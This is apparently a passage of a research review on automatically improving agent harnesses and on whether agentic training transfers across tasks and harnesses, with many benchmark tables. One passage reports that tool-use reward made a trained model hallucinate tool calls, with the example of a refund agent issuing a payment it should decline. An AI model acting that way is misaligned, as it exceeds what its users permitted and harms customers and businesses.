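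Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared rewriting prompts directly with reinforcement learning in *GEPA: Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning*. GEPA changes only prompts. A model reads the records of a few attempts along with any feedback, identifies what went wrong and writes a new prompt. The software keeps a pool of prompts that do best on different tasks and builds further versions from them. On Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, GEPA beat a common reinforcement-learning method called GRPO by up to about 20 points and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts.

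GEPA probably needs fewer attempts because it uses more of the information in each one. Reinforcement learning reduces an attempt to a score, while a model that reads an error message can often identify exactly what to fix. The result may not hold for larger models or much longer training, where reinforcement learning has more chance to find methods that are hard to put into a prompt.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) extended the search from prompts to the whole harness. A coding agent reads the code, scores and trajectories of earlier versions and writes a new one. Unlike GEPA, the agent can add a tool or change the loop.

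Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSaddler*, added more safeguards against edits that help only on the tasks that prompted them. Their method works in rounds:

1. The agent attempts a small batch of training tasks.
2. A model investigates the failures, using both the trajectories and the harness's code, and writes an edit.
3. The agent repeats the batch. If its score rises, it also attempts a separate set of development tasks.
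4. A model compares the results from before and after the edit, and records what the edit fixed and what it broke. The next version can combine edits from any earlier ones.

At the end, the software selects the version with the highest development score, and the researchers test it on a third set of tasks. For SWE-bench Pro, the training tasks came from one software project, the development tasks from two others and the test tasks from three more. Park and colleagues also ran GEPA and Meta-Harness for comparison, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The table gives average pass rates on the test tasks over three runs.

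| Benchmark | Original harness | GEPA | Meta-Harness | AutoSaddler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 (assistant tasks on a simulated phone) | 53.0% | 54.6% | 53.2% | 62.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 37.3% | 42.5% | 35.3% | 46.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.0% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 50.0% |

AutoSaddler's gains of 9 to 10 points are better evidence than LangChain's, since they were measured on tasks that weren't used to make the edits. But the three runs repeated only the final test, not the search for a harness. When Park and colleagues repeated the whole search on GAIA2, the new harness scored 58.6% instead of 62.0%. The Terminal-Bench test has only 40 tasks, and AutoSaddler solved on average just one more than a harness that experts had tuned by hand. The low scores for GEPA and Meta-Harness are also somewhat uncertain, because Park and colleagues had to adapt both methods to some of these benchmarks.

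The experiments also suggest that editing code and tools is safer than editing wording. Both kinds of edit fixed failures at about the same rate (55% for code and tools, 58% for wording), but edits to code and tools broke working cases about half as often (8% against 17%). When Park and colleagues removed their rules about what to edit, however, 91.5% of the edits changed only wording.

Selection on separate tasks mattered most. When Park and colleagues removed it, along with the review of what each edit had broken, the score on GAIA2 fell to 50.6%, below that of the original harness. In one round of that experiment, the model added a tool for sending users progress messages and made the harness redirect the agent's ordinary messages to that tool. The agent then failed 22% of the development tasks it had previously solved, up from 8%. The edit stayed because the reduced method didn't check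 for such damage.

### Moving an improved harness to other models and tasks

Unlike a fine-tuned adapter, an improved harness might also help other models. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench in *MemoHarness*. MemoHarness stores a diagnosis of every practice attempt, including which part of the harness seems to have caused a failure. For each new task, it finds similar past cases and uses them to adjust the harness, without access to the right answer.

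Huang and colleagues developed their harness with GPT-5.3-Codex, whose pass rate rose from 72.2% to 80.6%. They then used it unchanged with six other models, and all six improved, by 10 points on average. The gains ranged from 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 to 23.3 for GLM-5, and without GLM-5 the average is about 7 points. The improvement in every model is encouraging, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The test had only 18 tasks, so 10 points is less than two tasks per model, and Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

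AutoSaddler provides some further support. A harness it developed with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's score on GAIA2 by 5.6 points. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *Self-Harness* that good harness design is specific to each model, because models behave differently. Both could be right, since a harness developed with another model can beat a model's original harness and still fall short of one developed for that model.

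All of these methods need practice tasks with known answers, which many businesses lack. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to do without them in *Harness²*. For each new task, the agent makes one attempt with the current harness and two with edited versions. A model compares the three attempts and combines the edits that seem to have helped, then the agent tries again. One round raised scores by up to 11.5 points on an office-work benchmark and up to 11.8 points on a legal-work benchmark.

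This means four attempts at every task instead of one, plus the work of writing the edits. By default, Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote the edits for agents that ran on GLM-5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, so some of the gain may come from Opus's knowledge of the work. However, Xu and colleagues also report gains when the same model wrote the edits and ran the agent. The refund shop would also need a realistic copy of its systems, because it could not let an agent practise four times on a real customer's payment.

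### Self-improved harnesses on unfamiliar games

The most careful test of whether such improvements carry over to new tasks gave a much weaker result. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) used ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small grid-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the objects do and how to complete each level. Scores run from 0 to 100 and depend on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it takes compared with humans.

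For each of nine combinations of model and reasoning setting, the researchers had the model build a harness for playing the games in three separate runs, giving 27 harnesses. The model then received its code and its scores, costs and trajectories from five development games, and could revise the harness. It went through this revision step twice. No human edited the code or gave advice. The researchers tested every version on 20 games that were not used in the revisions.

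After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the five development games but only 2.80 on the 20 held-out ones, from a starting point of 24.54. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be a small loss, zero or a useful improvement. Fifteen harnesses improved and twelve got worse. Repeated tests of one unchanged harness varied with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so some of those changes were noise.

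Individual revisions could still make a large difference. One revision changed how GPT-5.6 Sol managed its memory and actions, and raised the held-out score from 29.24 to 53.56 at almost the same running cost. Another revision for Sol replaced a continuous chain of model calls with separate calls and brief notes. It cut the cost per game from $31.39 to $7.18, but the score fell from 43.95 to 21.99.

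Unlike AutoSaddler, Lehmann and Vahdati's procedure had no step for rejecting a bad revision. The models could keep the old version, but in 54 revisions they never did. When the researchers went back and chose the version of each harness that had scored best on the development games, the average held-out gain rose to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68), and the number of harnesses that got worse fell from twelve to five. They thought of this rule only after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a fresh test, but the result agrees with what Park and colleagues found when they removed selection from AutoSaddler.

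However, selection does not guarantee a gain. Lehmann and Vahdati cite a Terminal-Bench experiment in which harnesses chosen on separate validation tasks gained little on average on new ones. The ARC-AGI-3 study allowed only two revisions based on five games, while AutoSaddler went through about 50 rounds on GAIA2. A model may need more feedback to tell a general weakness from a quirk of one game.

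People have developed much better harnesses for the same games. Researchers helped design one called Tycho, which scores 100 on every public game with Claude Opus 5. At the same reasoning setting, the harnesses that Opus 5 built and revised itself average 39.95 on the 20 public games that were held out. Human guidance may not explain the whole gap, because Tycho's developers used all the public games when choosing their final design, and Tycho gives the model access to a complete record of play. Tycho also calls the model roughly 600 to 1,060 times per game, while the harnesses that Opus 5 built relied mainly on code written in advance and called the model only 14 to 18 times.

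## Does agentic training carry over to new kinds of task?

Agentic training can carry over to new kinds of task, mainly when the training tasks are varied. A model trained on a single kind of task usually gets better at that kind and slightly worse at others. Most of the evidence comes from small open-weight models, because developers of closed frontier models do not publish their training tasks.

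Developers who skip fine-tuning rely, usually without spelling it out, on an argument like this:

1. Practice on many tasks with tools builds general skills, such as planning, checking work and recovering from errors.
2. Most jobs draw mainly on those skills.
3. The context window can hold whatever is peculiar to a job, such as its rules and tool descriptions.
4. Training a model for a particular job is therefore unnecessary.

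The kettle example fits this pattern. The model recovered from the rejected payment by reading the error and correcting the sum, which is a general skill, while the harness supplied the shop's refund policy and tool descriptions. The three premises, if true, imply that a general model can do the job, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because further training might still make the model better or cheaper.

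### A new task or a new environment

In this research, an environment is the world an agent acts in: its tools, its data and the rules that determine what each action does. If a refund agent that has only handled kettles gets a request about a broken toaster, it has a new task in a familiar environment. If the same agent has to schedule hospital staff, it is in a new environment, with different tools and different ways to fail. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They point out that much of the reported evidence for generalisation from reinforcement learning concerns new tasks in similar environments, while supporting the first premise requires evidence from new environments.

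Their study, done at Meta, looked for it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, with reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and then tested it in others. All four environments present the world as text:

- WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request.
- Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box across a grid to a target without getting it stuck.
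- ALFWorld consists of household chores, such as finding an apple and slicing it.
- SciWorld involves similar handling of objects in a laboratory, with more tools and longer procedures.

The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on some of its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows the fine-tuned model's success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

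| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

The model gained between 20 and 61 points on new tasks in the environment it had trained in, but all twelve of its scores in the other environments fell. Liu and colleagues also trained a version that had not been trained on the demonstrations. Four of its six scores in unfamiliar environments fell, and the other two, both in Sokoban, rose by less than two points each.

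Training in a similar environment did not prevent the model's score from falling. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving objects around rooms, but training in ALFWorld cut the SciWorld score from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, cut it only to 13.0%. Liu and colleagues describe this as stronger generalisation from Sokoban than from the more realistic household setting of ALFWorld, although both kinds of training lowered the score.

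They attribute the pattern to two properties of the training environment: how much the agent has to read at each step, and how long a plan it needs. The agent read about 3,100 characters per step in Sokoban and about 1,600 in ALFWorld. Training in SciWorld and Sokoban, which both combine long attempts with a lot of text, did the least damage overall. But with only four environments, many other differences could produce the same ranking. The planning measure is also crude, because it counts every failed attempt as 50 steps. Three of the four environments average between 42 and 44 steps, so the measure mainly separates WebShop, at 34, from the rest.

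The evidence that the amount of text matters is stronger, because the researchers varied it and measured the effect. In about half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to what the model saw, such as the colour of a wall. This raised the combined score in unfamiliar environments in all six comparisons, by a relative 6% to 43%. However, 14 of the 15 individual scores were still below the starting model's, so training in one environment still mostly hurt performance in others.

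Written reasoning helped in a similar way. After training in ALFWorld, the model scored 15.2% in WebShop when it reasoned before acting and 0.8% when it didn't. Leaving out the reasoning raised the score in ALFWorld from 73% to 77%, so a developer who tested only there would have chosen the version that did far worse in WebShop.

These results apply more directly to a company that fine-tunes a small model for one job than to a frontier model. Llama-3.1-8B is small and old, and each version was trained in only one environment, while frontier developers train far larger models on many kinds of task. Still, the results show that the first premise does not hold for all practice with tools. All four environments require planning and several penalise mistakes, yet what the model learned in one did not help it in the others.

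### What variety adds

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that publishes its models' weights, tested the effect of more varied practice. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists about 85,000 agentic training tasks. Roughly 50,000 involve searching the web, 25,000 involve fixing code, and 6,000 are problems to solve by running code. The remaining 4,417 are general tasks in 1,827 invented environments, which an agent built as follows:

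1. It received a category of task, such as planning a trip, then collected or generated relevant data and stored it in a database.
2. It wrote tools for using the data, such as one that lists the hotels in a given city.
3. It wrote a simple task, a solution that worked only through those tools, and a program to check answers.
4. It made the task harder in stages, updating the solution and the checking program and adding tools where necessary.

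DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. The remaining tasks were still hard. On a sample of 50 of them, GPT-5 solved 62% on the first attempt and DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2-Exp, solved 12%.

To find out whether this practice carried over, DeepSeek took a version of V3.2 that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, and trained it only on the invented tasks. It then tested the model on three benchmarks whose tools and environments were not in the training. Tau2Bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe test work with services reached through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The model's scores rose substantially on all three benchmarks. V3.2-Exp, whose agentic practice covered only code and search, showed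 no improvement on them.

The first result supports transfer from broad training. Planning a trip teaches a model nothing about phone contracts, so the model must have learned something that applies to both. The second result counts against transfer from coding alone. Fixing code also requires an agent to plan, check its work and recover from errors, so V3.2-Exp should have improved too if practising those skills in one setting were enough.

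The comparison has two weaknesses. V3.2-Exp was a finished model, and DeepSeek did not match the two models on how much training they received or what else that training included. The invented tasks also resemble the benchmarks because each environment comes with its own unfamiliar tools, whereas coding and search agents keep using the same few. Part of the gain may therefore be skill at using new tools, such as reading a tool's description and filling in its fields correctly. That skill is valuable to a company with its own tools, but it is narrower than planning.

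A study with a larger set of environments gives some idea of which skills carry over. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present Agent World Model, a method for generating environments automatically. They used it to create 1,000 environments, each simulating a service such as a shop, bank or travel site. Each has a database, ten tasks and an average of 35 tools, and generating 100 environments cost about $57. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 with reinforcement learning on 526 of the environments, then tested the models on three benchmarks they had not tailored the training to. The table gives scores before and after training.

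| Benchmark | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 (calling functions correctly) | 54.9 → 64.5 | 53.8 → 65.9 | 61.3 → 70.2 |
| Tau2Bench | 15.8 → 22.6 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 36.7 → 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 6.2 → 6.7 | 6.7 → 11.2 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

All nine scores rose, though those on MCP-Universe were still very low. But when Wang and colleagues trained the smallest model on only 10 environments, its scores dropped sharply. Training on 100 gave much better scores, and training on 526 gave better scores still. This fits Meta's finding that training on a single environment does harm, and suggests that the harm comes from training too narrowly.

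The gains were largest on easy tasks. On BFCLv3, the middle-sized model gained 26.7 points on the tasks that needed the fewest tool calls, 15.3 on the middle group and 1.1 on the hardest. On Tau2Bench the gain fell less, from 9.3 points to 4.5. Much of what carried over was probably the ability to use unfamiliar tools correctly, since training that mainly improved planning and recovery should have helped long tasks at least as much as short ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that success on hard tasks depends on abilities the model already had.

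Bad habits can carry over too. None of the training tasks required the model to refuse, and the reward always encouraged tool use. The middle-sized model's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 on the part of BFCLv3 that tests for hallucinated tool calls, and Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to that reward. A refund agent with this habit might issue a payment when it should decline.

A model trained on tasks close to a benchmark can still score higher on it than a model trained more broadly. Wang and colleagues compared their models with ones trained on EnvScaler, a set of 191 environments built from existing collections of tasks. At the middle size, the EnvScaler model scored 39.4 on Tau2Bench, about six points more than theirs, but its score on BFCLv3 fell from 53.8 to 36.8. They suspect that some of the tasks behind EnvScaler overlap with those in Tau2Bench.

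A language model can simulate the practice environments, so they don't have to be working software. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated about 15,000 tasks, each with its own small set of imaginary tools. A language model made up the tools' replies and played the customer. The researchers left important details out of each request so that the agent had to ask for them, as a refund agent must when a customer forgets the order number. They also added 4,000 search and mathematics problems to the training. Their trained models, with 8 to 14 billion weights, beat a model with 32 billion on several agent benchmarks with unfamiliar tools.

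### How far coding practice goes

Training on one coding benchmark might at least help with other software development tasks. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, tested this in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They compared each of seven public models that other groups had fine-tuned to do well on SWE-bench with the model it came from.

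Three of the four tests used the code of Django, the project that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a function from its description, complete a half-written one, or find and repair a broken one. The fourth test, LiveCodeBench, has self-contained programming problems. Scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in 10. One of the models, Skywork-SWE, had improved from 7.0% to 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but its score for repairing Django functions fell from 47.4% to 41.8%.

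The researchers themselves then fine-tuned two models on each of the three Django tasks. Each of the six resulting versions improved at the task it was trained on. In the 18 comparisons on other tasks, 13 scores fell and 5 rose.

Many of these changes are small, and each score comes from a single run, so the safest reading is that the training did not help with other tasks. The test conditions may also have put the seven public models at a disadvantage. Their developers had trained them to work through a harness, where they could open files and run tests, but Shibaev and colleagues gave them a single prompt and no tools. The next section covers whether training carries over to a different harness. The largest models had 32 billion weights. Of the seven, only DeepSWE-Preview improved on more tests than it got worse on. Its developers used reinforcement learning and started from a newer model,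 and either could explain the result.

Alibaba's Qwen team got a more encouraging result from narrow training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that predict what an environment will return after an agent acts, such as the output of a command. Reinforcement learning with command-line examples alone improved predictions for the command line by 14.2 points on a 100-point scale. It also improved predictions for software engineering by 11.5 points, web search by 11.8 and other tool calls by 5.0.

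The team concludes that the model learned general facts about environments, such as how errors spread from one step to the next. But predicting the result of an action is different from choosing a good action. The gains also appeared within the first ten training steps, in a model with no earlier training in this kind of prediction. The model may partly have learned what form of answer the graders rewarded, which would help in every environment.

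### Do most jobs need the same skills?

Scores that DeepSeek collected for its rivals in late 2025 suggest that success at different jobs doesn't depend mainly on the same skills, because the better model on one benchmark was sometimes far worse on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5 by 68.0% to 55.3% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but lost by 54.9% to 24.1% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The ranking differed even between two benchmarks for general tool use. Claude led by 38.6% to 29.0% on Tool-Decathlon, while GPT-5 led by 50.9% to 33.3% on MCP-Mark.

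Those models are now old, and some of the gaps may come from the harness or settings used in each test. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *OmniaBench*, which tested frontier models in a wide range of business and consumer scenarios. The models had different strengths and weaknesses, and some specialised in particular domains.

The second premise still roughly holds when models differ greatly in ability. Shibaev and colleagues note that stronger models tend to beat weaker ones on most coding tasks, and that rankings become unreliable mainly among models with similar scores. A company can reasonably expect a frontier model to do better at the company's task than a much weaker one, but it has far less reason to expect the top model on a coding leaderboard to be the best at handling refunds.

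### Can the context supply the rest?

If the third premise is right, one general agent, given a description of each new environment, should be able to work in many of them without further engineering. Bandel and colleagues (2026) tested this with five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. They wrote software to connect the agents to each benchmark but did not adapt how the agents solved its tasks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes the experiment as the closest precedent for its own. Rodionov reports that, among the closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the agent design did. He does not say how much each explained, and he adds that the design still made a difference for any given model.

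This suggests that success across different environments depends in large part on the model's weights. It does not show that the models' abilities transferred from other kinds of task, because developers may have trained the models on tasks like those in the benchmarks. The result also depends on which models and agent designs Bandel and colleagues chose. Adding a very weak model would probably have increased the share of the variation explained by the model, and adding a very poor agent design would probably have reduced it.

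Rodionov's own experiments expose a weakness in the third premise. He used the same code, instructions and tools to run a Codex-based agent on ARC-AGI-3 games, mazes and command-line tasks. It scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 than an agent designed for those games, even though the specialised agent had no extra information about their rules.

One difference was who restarted a level. When Rodionov told the model not to restart levels and had a script do it after each lost game, the general agent closed between 34% and 60% of the gap. The model had not made the best use of the description it was given, which already explained when to restart. Some of the improvement may also have come from changes in how much computation the model used, an effect Rodionov did not isolate.

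Extra context could even hurt performance. In another experiment, the agent worked through seven tutorial mazes before the scored one. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores at both reasoning settings tested. They helped the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at one setting and had small, mixed effects at a higher one.

So putting a job's rules in the context window is not always enough. But in the case of the restarts, a few lines of code recovered much of the loss, so this failure is not necessarily a reason to train a model.

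### Transfer or prior practice?

When a closed frontier model does well at an unfamiliar job, general skills may have carried over from other tasks, or the developer may have trained the model on something very similar. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they do not know what tasks the model was trained on. DeepSeek's list gives the number of training tasks of each type and where they came from, but Anthropic names only broad categories of data for Claude Mythos 5.

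DeepSeek first trains a separate specialist model in each of six areas, including mathematics, programming and agentic search, and then trains a single general model on the specialists' output. After further reinforcement learning, the general model performs about as well as the specialists. A customer could easily mistake it for a model whose general skills carry over to new kinds of task, although it has had direct practice in all six areas.

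Meta's experiment also shows how much prior practice can matter. Training in Sokoban cut the model's WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% if the model had first been given extra fine-tuning on demonstrations and recorded attempts, which included WebShop. That fine-tuning did not include Sokoban, and training in WebShop then lowered the model's Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0%, whereas the Sokoban score barely changed in the model without the extra fine-tuning.

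Whether a model does well because of general skills or practice on similar tasks matters most for unusual jobs. If a model handles shop refunds well because its developer trained it on thousands of simulated shops, a small marine insurer can infer little about how it would handle claims. The insurer has more reason for confidence if the model relies on general skills. A benchmark published after the model's release can rule out memorised answers, but not practice on similar tasks.

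The most direct way to answer the question would be to train otherwise identical models with and without a given kind of task. Only the developer of a closed frontier model can do that. The insurer can still test the model on the insurer's own past claims. This would show how well the model does that job, but not how much of its performance would remain if the job changed.

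## Does agentic training carry over to harnesses the model has not seen?

Agentic training carries over only partly to an unfamiliar harness. A model trained to imitate trajectories from a single harness can even perform worse in other harnesses than it did before training. Training in several harnesses reduces this harm, and perhaps so does using reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Most of the controlled evidence comes from small open-weight models (4 to 32 billion parameters), as it does for new kinds of task.

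In these experiments the tasks stay the same and only the harness changes. The refund shop would be in this situation if it moved its agent to a harness that expects calls in a different format. The model might still be able to work out the $59 refund (task competence) but not to request it in the new format (interface competence). *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms and tests whether a model can learn the two abilities separately.

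### The same tasks in different formats

One of their tests ran Qwen3-4B on the part of the function-calling benchmark BFCLv3 that takes several rounds of calls. The harnesses differed mainly in whether the model had to write calls in its native tool-call format, in JSON (a common format for structured data) or in Python. In Python, the kettle refund might be process_refund(amount=59), while in JSON it would be a record with one field for the tool's name and another for the amount.

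The researchers fine-tuned the model on successful trajectories that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced in either one harness or all three. The table gives success rates on new tasks, averaged over four training runs.

| Trained in | Native calls | JSON | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.6% | 33.5% | 28.2% |
| Native calls | 53.8% | 0.1% | 14.2% |
| JSON | 23.4% | 47.7% | 30.7% |
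| Python | 31.5% | 33.8% | 47.7% |
| All three | 60.2% | 50.2% | 49.1% |

Training on native calls raised the model's score in that harness by 9 points but left it unable to work in JSON. Other combinations of training and test harness lowered scores less, and training in Python left the JSON score unchanged. The model trained in all three harnesses beat each single-harness model in the harness that model was trained in, but it also trained on more trajectories.

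None of the models had been trained in a fourth harness, which used XML (another structured format). In that harness, training on native calls alone cut the success rate from 20.6% to 2.5%, while the model trained in all three other harnesses stayed close to the starting model. Lee and colleagues found much the same on their other benchmarks. In an unseen harness, the model trained in three harnesses always beat the worst single-harness model, by 10 to 66 points. But it clearly beat the starting model on only two benchmarks, MedAgentBench, which uses medical records, and AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps.

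### Harness rehearsal

When a trained model fails in a new harness, it may not have learned the tasks, or it may be unable to express what it learned. To separate the two, the researchers invented harness rehearsal, which gives the model the answer and trains only the handling of the interface. It works like this:

1. A program takes a training task with a known solution and writes out the operations that carry it out. One example tells the model to list the files in a folder, take the first name that does not begin with a dot, and create a new file with that name in its title.
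2. A model follows these instructions in the target harness, the one in which the researchers will later test the trained model.
3. The researchers keep the trajectories that pass the task's original check.
4. They fine-tune the model under study on those trajectories.

They compared rehearsal with task supervision, which here means ordinary training on successful trajectories taken only from harnesses other than the target. The last column of the table shows the result of ordinary training in the target harness itself. Terminus-2 is a command-line harness, and Reasoning Gym is a set of automatically generated puzzles.

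| Benchmark and target harness | Untrained | Task supervision only | Rehearsal only | Both | Trained in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, native calls | 44.6% | 8.5% | 32.5% | 58.8% | 55.2% |
| MedAgentBench, Terminus-2 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 34.4% | 21.7% |
| Reasoning Gym, Terminus-2 | 18.0% | 19.8% | 20.0% | 37.0% | 54.7% |

On BFCLv3, the model that scored 8.5% in its native format had learned the tasks, since it scored 47.4% in JSON and 52.5% in Python, the two formats it had trained in. Adding rehearsal let it use that knowledge in the native format too, raising its score there to 58.8%. However, either kind of training on its own left the model worse than it was before training. The rise from 8.5% to 58.8% therefore comes mostly from avoiding this damage, and the gain over the untrained model is 14 points.

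Rehearsal itself harms performance in other harnesses. When the model rehearsed only native calls, its scores in JSON and Python fell to almost zero. A model can therefore lose the ability to use an interface even when its training contains hardly any new task knowledge.

Reasoning Gym gives the cleanest test, because rehearsal there consisted only of copying out a supplied answer and could not teach the model how to solve a puzzle. The combination still helped far more than either part. But it fell 18 points short of ordinary training in the target harness, so task and interface competence do not account for everything the model learns from a full example. A possible flaw in the design is that the model that produced the rehearsal trajectories had trained on tasks in the target harness, so the trajectories may contain some of what it learned there.

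### Coding agents outside their training harness

Coding agents built on larger models show a similar pattern. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, one on trajectories from the minimal mini-swe-agent harness and the other on trajectories from the more elaborate OpenHands. Each copy was trained on about 12,000 successful trajectories, which the same stronger model had produced on tasks from the same collection. The copy trained in mini-swe-agent solved 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified problems in that harness but 19.0% in OpenHands. The copy trained in OpenHands solved 53.5% in that harness and 28.0% in mini-swe-agent.

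The untrained model had scored 22.0% in OpenHands. Training on thousands of examples of fixing code in mini-swe-agent therefore brought no benefit in OpenHands, although the two harnesses present the same bug reports and projects.

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four fine-tuned coding models that other groups had already published. They ran these models in four harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, along with the two original models. The first three fine-tuned models in the table were fine-tuned from Qwen3-32B, and the Nebius model from Qwen3-30B.

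| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (untrained) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B (untrained) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

SWE-Lego's fall from 52.6% to 8.4% is a clear failure of interface competence. OpenCode could not parse the model's tool calls, so most attempts did not contain a single usable action. Converting the calls to OpenCode's format might have recovered much of the loss, but the study did not test this. The Nebius model's fall from 49.7% to 20.4% has no such simple explanation.

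Two other models at first failed completely in Claude Code because their developers had trained them for a context of 32,768 tokens, which conflicts with Claude Code's fixed output limit of 32,000 tokens. The table shows their scores after the researchers extended their context.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the gaps between harnesses, because the untrained models vary less. The untrained models do vary less in percentage points, with scores that span 21.0 and 13.6 points, compared with at least 27.8 for the fine-tuned models. But untrained Qwen3-32B loses a larger share of its best score than SERA and Nex-N1, which were trained from it. It falls from 29.0% to 8.0%, a loss of 72%, while they lose 51% and 69%. The wider gaps after fine-tuning therefore come partly from higher best scores, since a model whose best score is 29% cannot fall by 44 points.

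Comparing each fine-tuned model with its untrained version in the same harness gives a more favourable picture. The fine-tuned model did better in 15 of the 16 cases, all except SWE-Lego in OpenCode. SWE-Lego was trained on examples collected in OpenHands, yet it gained more in mini-swe-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6). So most of these models kept part of what they had learned when the harness changed, and some kept a lot. All these comparisons are somewhat uncertain because the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores come from published reports, while the researchers measured the scores in the other three harnesses themselves.

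The researchers suspected that a model learns its planning habits from its training harness, such as when to stop exploring the code and start changing it. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful Claude Code trajectories in which the agent wrote a plan and then followed it. The model's score rose from 42.8% to 52.8% in Claude Code, from 46.0% to 47.6% in OpenCode and from 35.4% to 39.2% in mini-swe-agent.

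When both the trained and untrained models wrote a plan first, the gains were 7.6, 2.0 and 5.2 points. The paper's headline gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent are larger because they compare the trained model with a plan to the untrained one without. A gain of 2 points is ten problems, so the OpenCode result is weak. The experiment shows that imitation in one harness need not harm a model in others. It can't show that planning was the reason, because the researchers did not train a comparison model on successful trajectories without plans.

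### Gains in unfamiliar harnesses

In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on office and household tasks, such as reading email and updating a helpdesk ticket, using imitation followed by reinforcement learning. They trained one version only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight harness for personal assistants. They trained another on the same tasks in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw (a more complex harness) and Codex.

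The version trained only in ZeroClaw improved there from 32.5% to 46.0%. It also improved in the two harnesses it had not seen, from 11.4% to 14.7% in OpenClaw and from 12.2% to 16.8% in Codex. These gains of 3.3 and 4.6 points are about a quarter and a third of the gain in ZeroClaw. The version trained in all three harnesses reached 20.9% in OpenClaw and 32.5% in Codex, but it had trained in both. Its gain in Codex was about four times that of the version trained only in ZeroClaw.

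The untrained model's scores also matter to anyone who builds custom tools. It scored nearly three times as high in ZeroClaw as in OpenClaw or Codex. ZeroClaw makes it easy to register a new tool, so the model could call the benchmark's tools directly. The other two do not, so Yu and colleagues had to describe the tools in SKILL.md files, the format for written procedures. Registering the tools directly may have made the tasks easier, although the harnesses differ in other ways, including the length of their prompts.

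Peng and colleagues also tested their main coding model in Kimi-CLI, a harness it had not seen. They had trained it on 107,000 trajectories, most from mini-swe-agent and about 12,000 from OpenHands. It solved 64.3% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-swe-agent, 62.1% in OpenHands and 45.0% in Kimi-CLI. OpenSWE-32B, another group's model, fell from 62.4% in OpenHands to 3.6% in Kimi-CLI. A third model, Scale-SWE, produced only malformed calls outside its own harness. Peng and colleagues credit their model's better transfer to the variety in its training data, but the three models also differ in their starting models and training tasks.

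A comparison within their results supports them somewhat better. In OpenHands, the model trained on about 12,000 OpenHands trajectories alone scored 53.5%, while the main model, trained on a similar number plus about 95,000 from mini-swe-agent, scored 62.1%. This looks like harness rehearsal on a larger scale, where a modest amount of practice in one harness lets a model use there what it learned in another. The larger collection also contained new tasks and partly successful attempts, so the comparison was not a controlled test.

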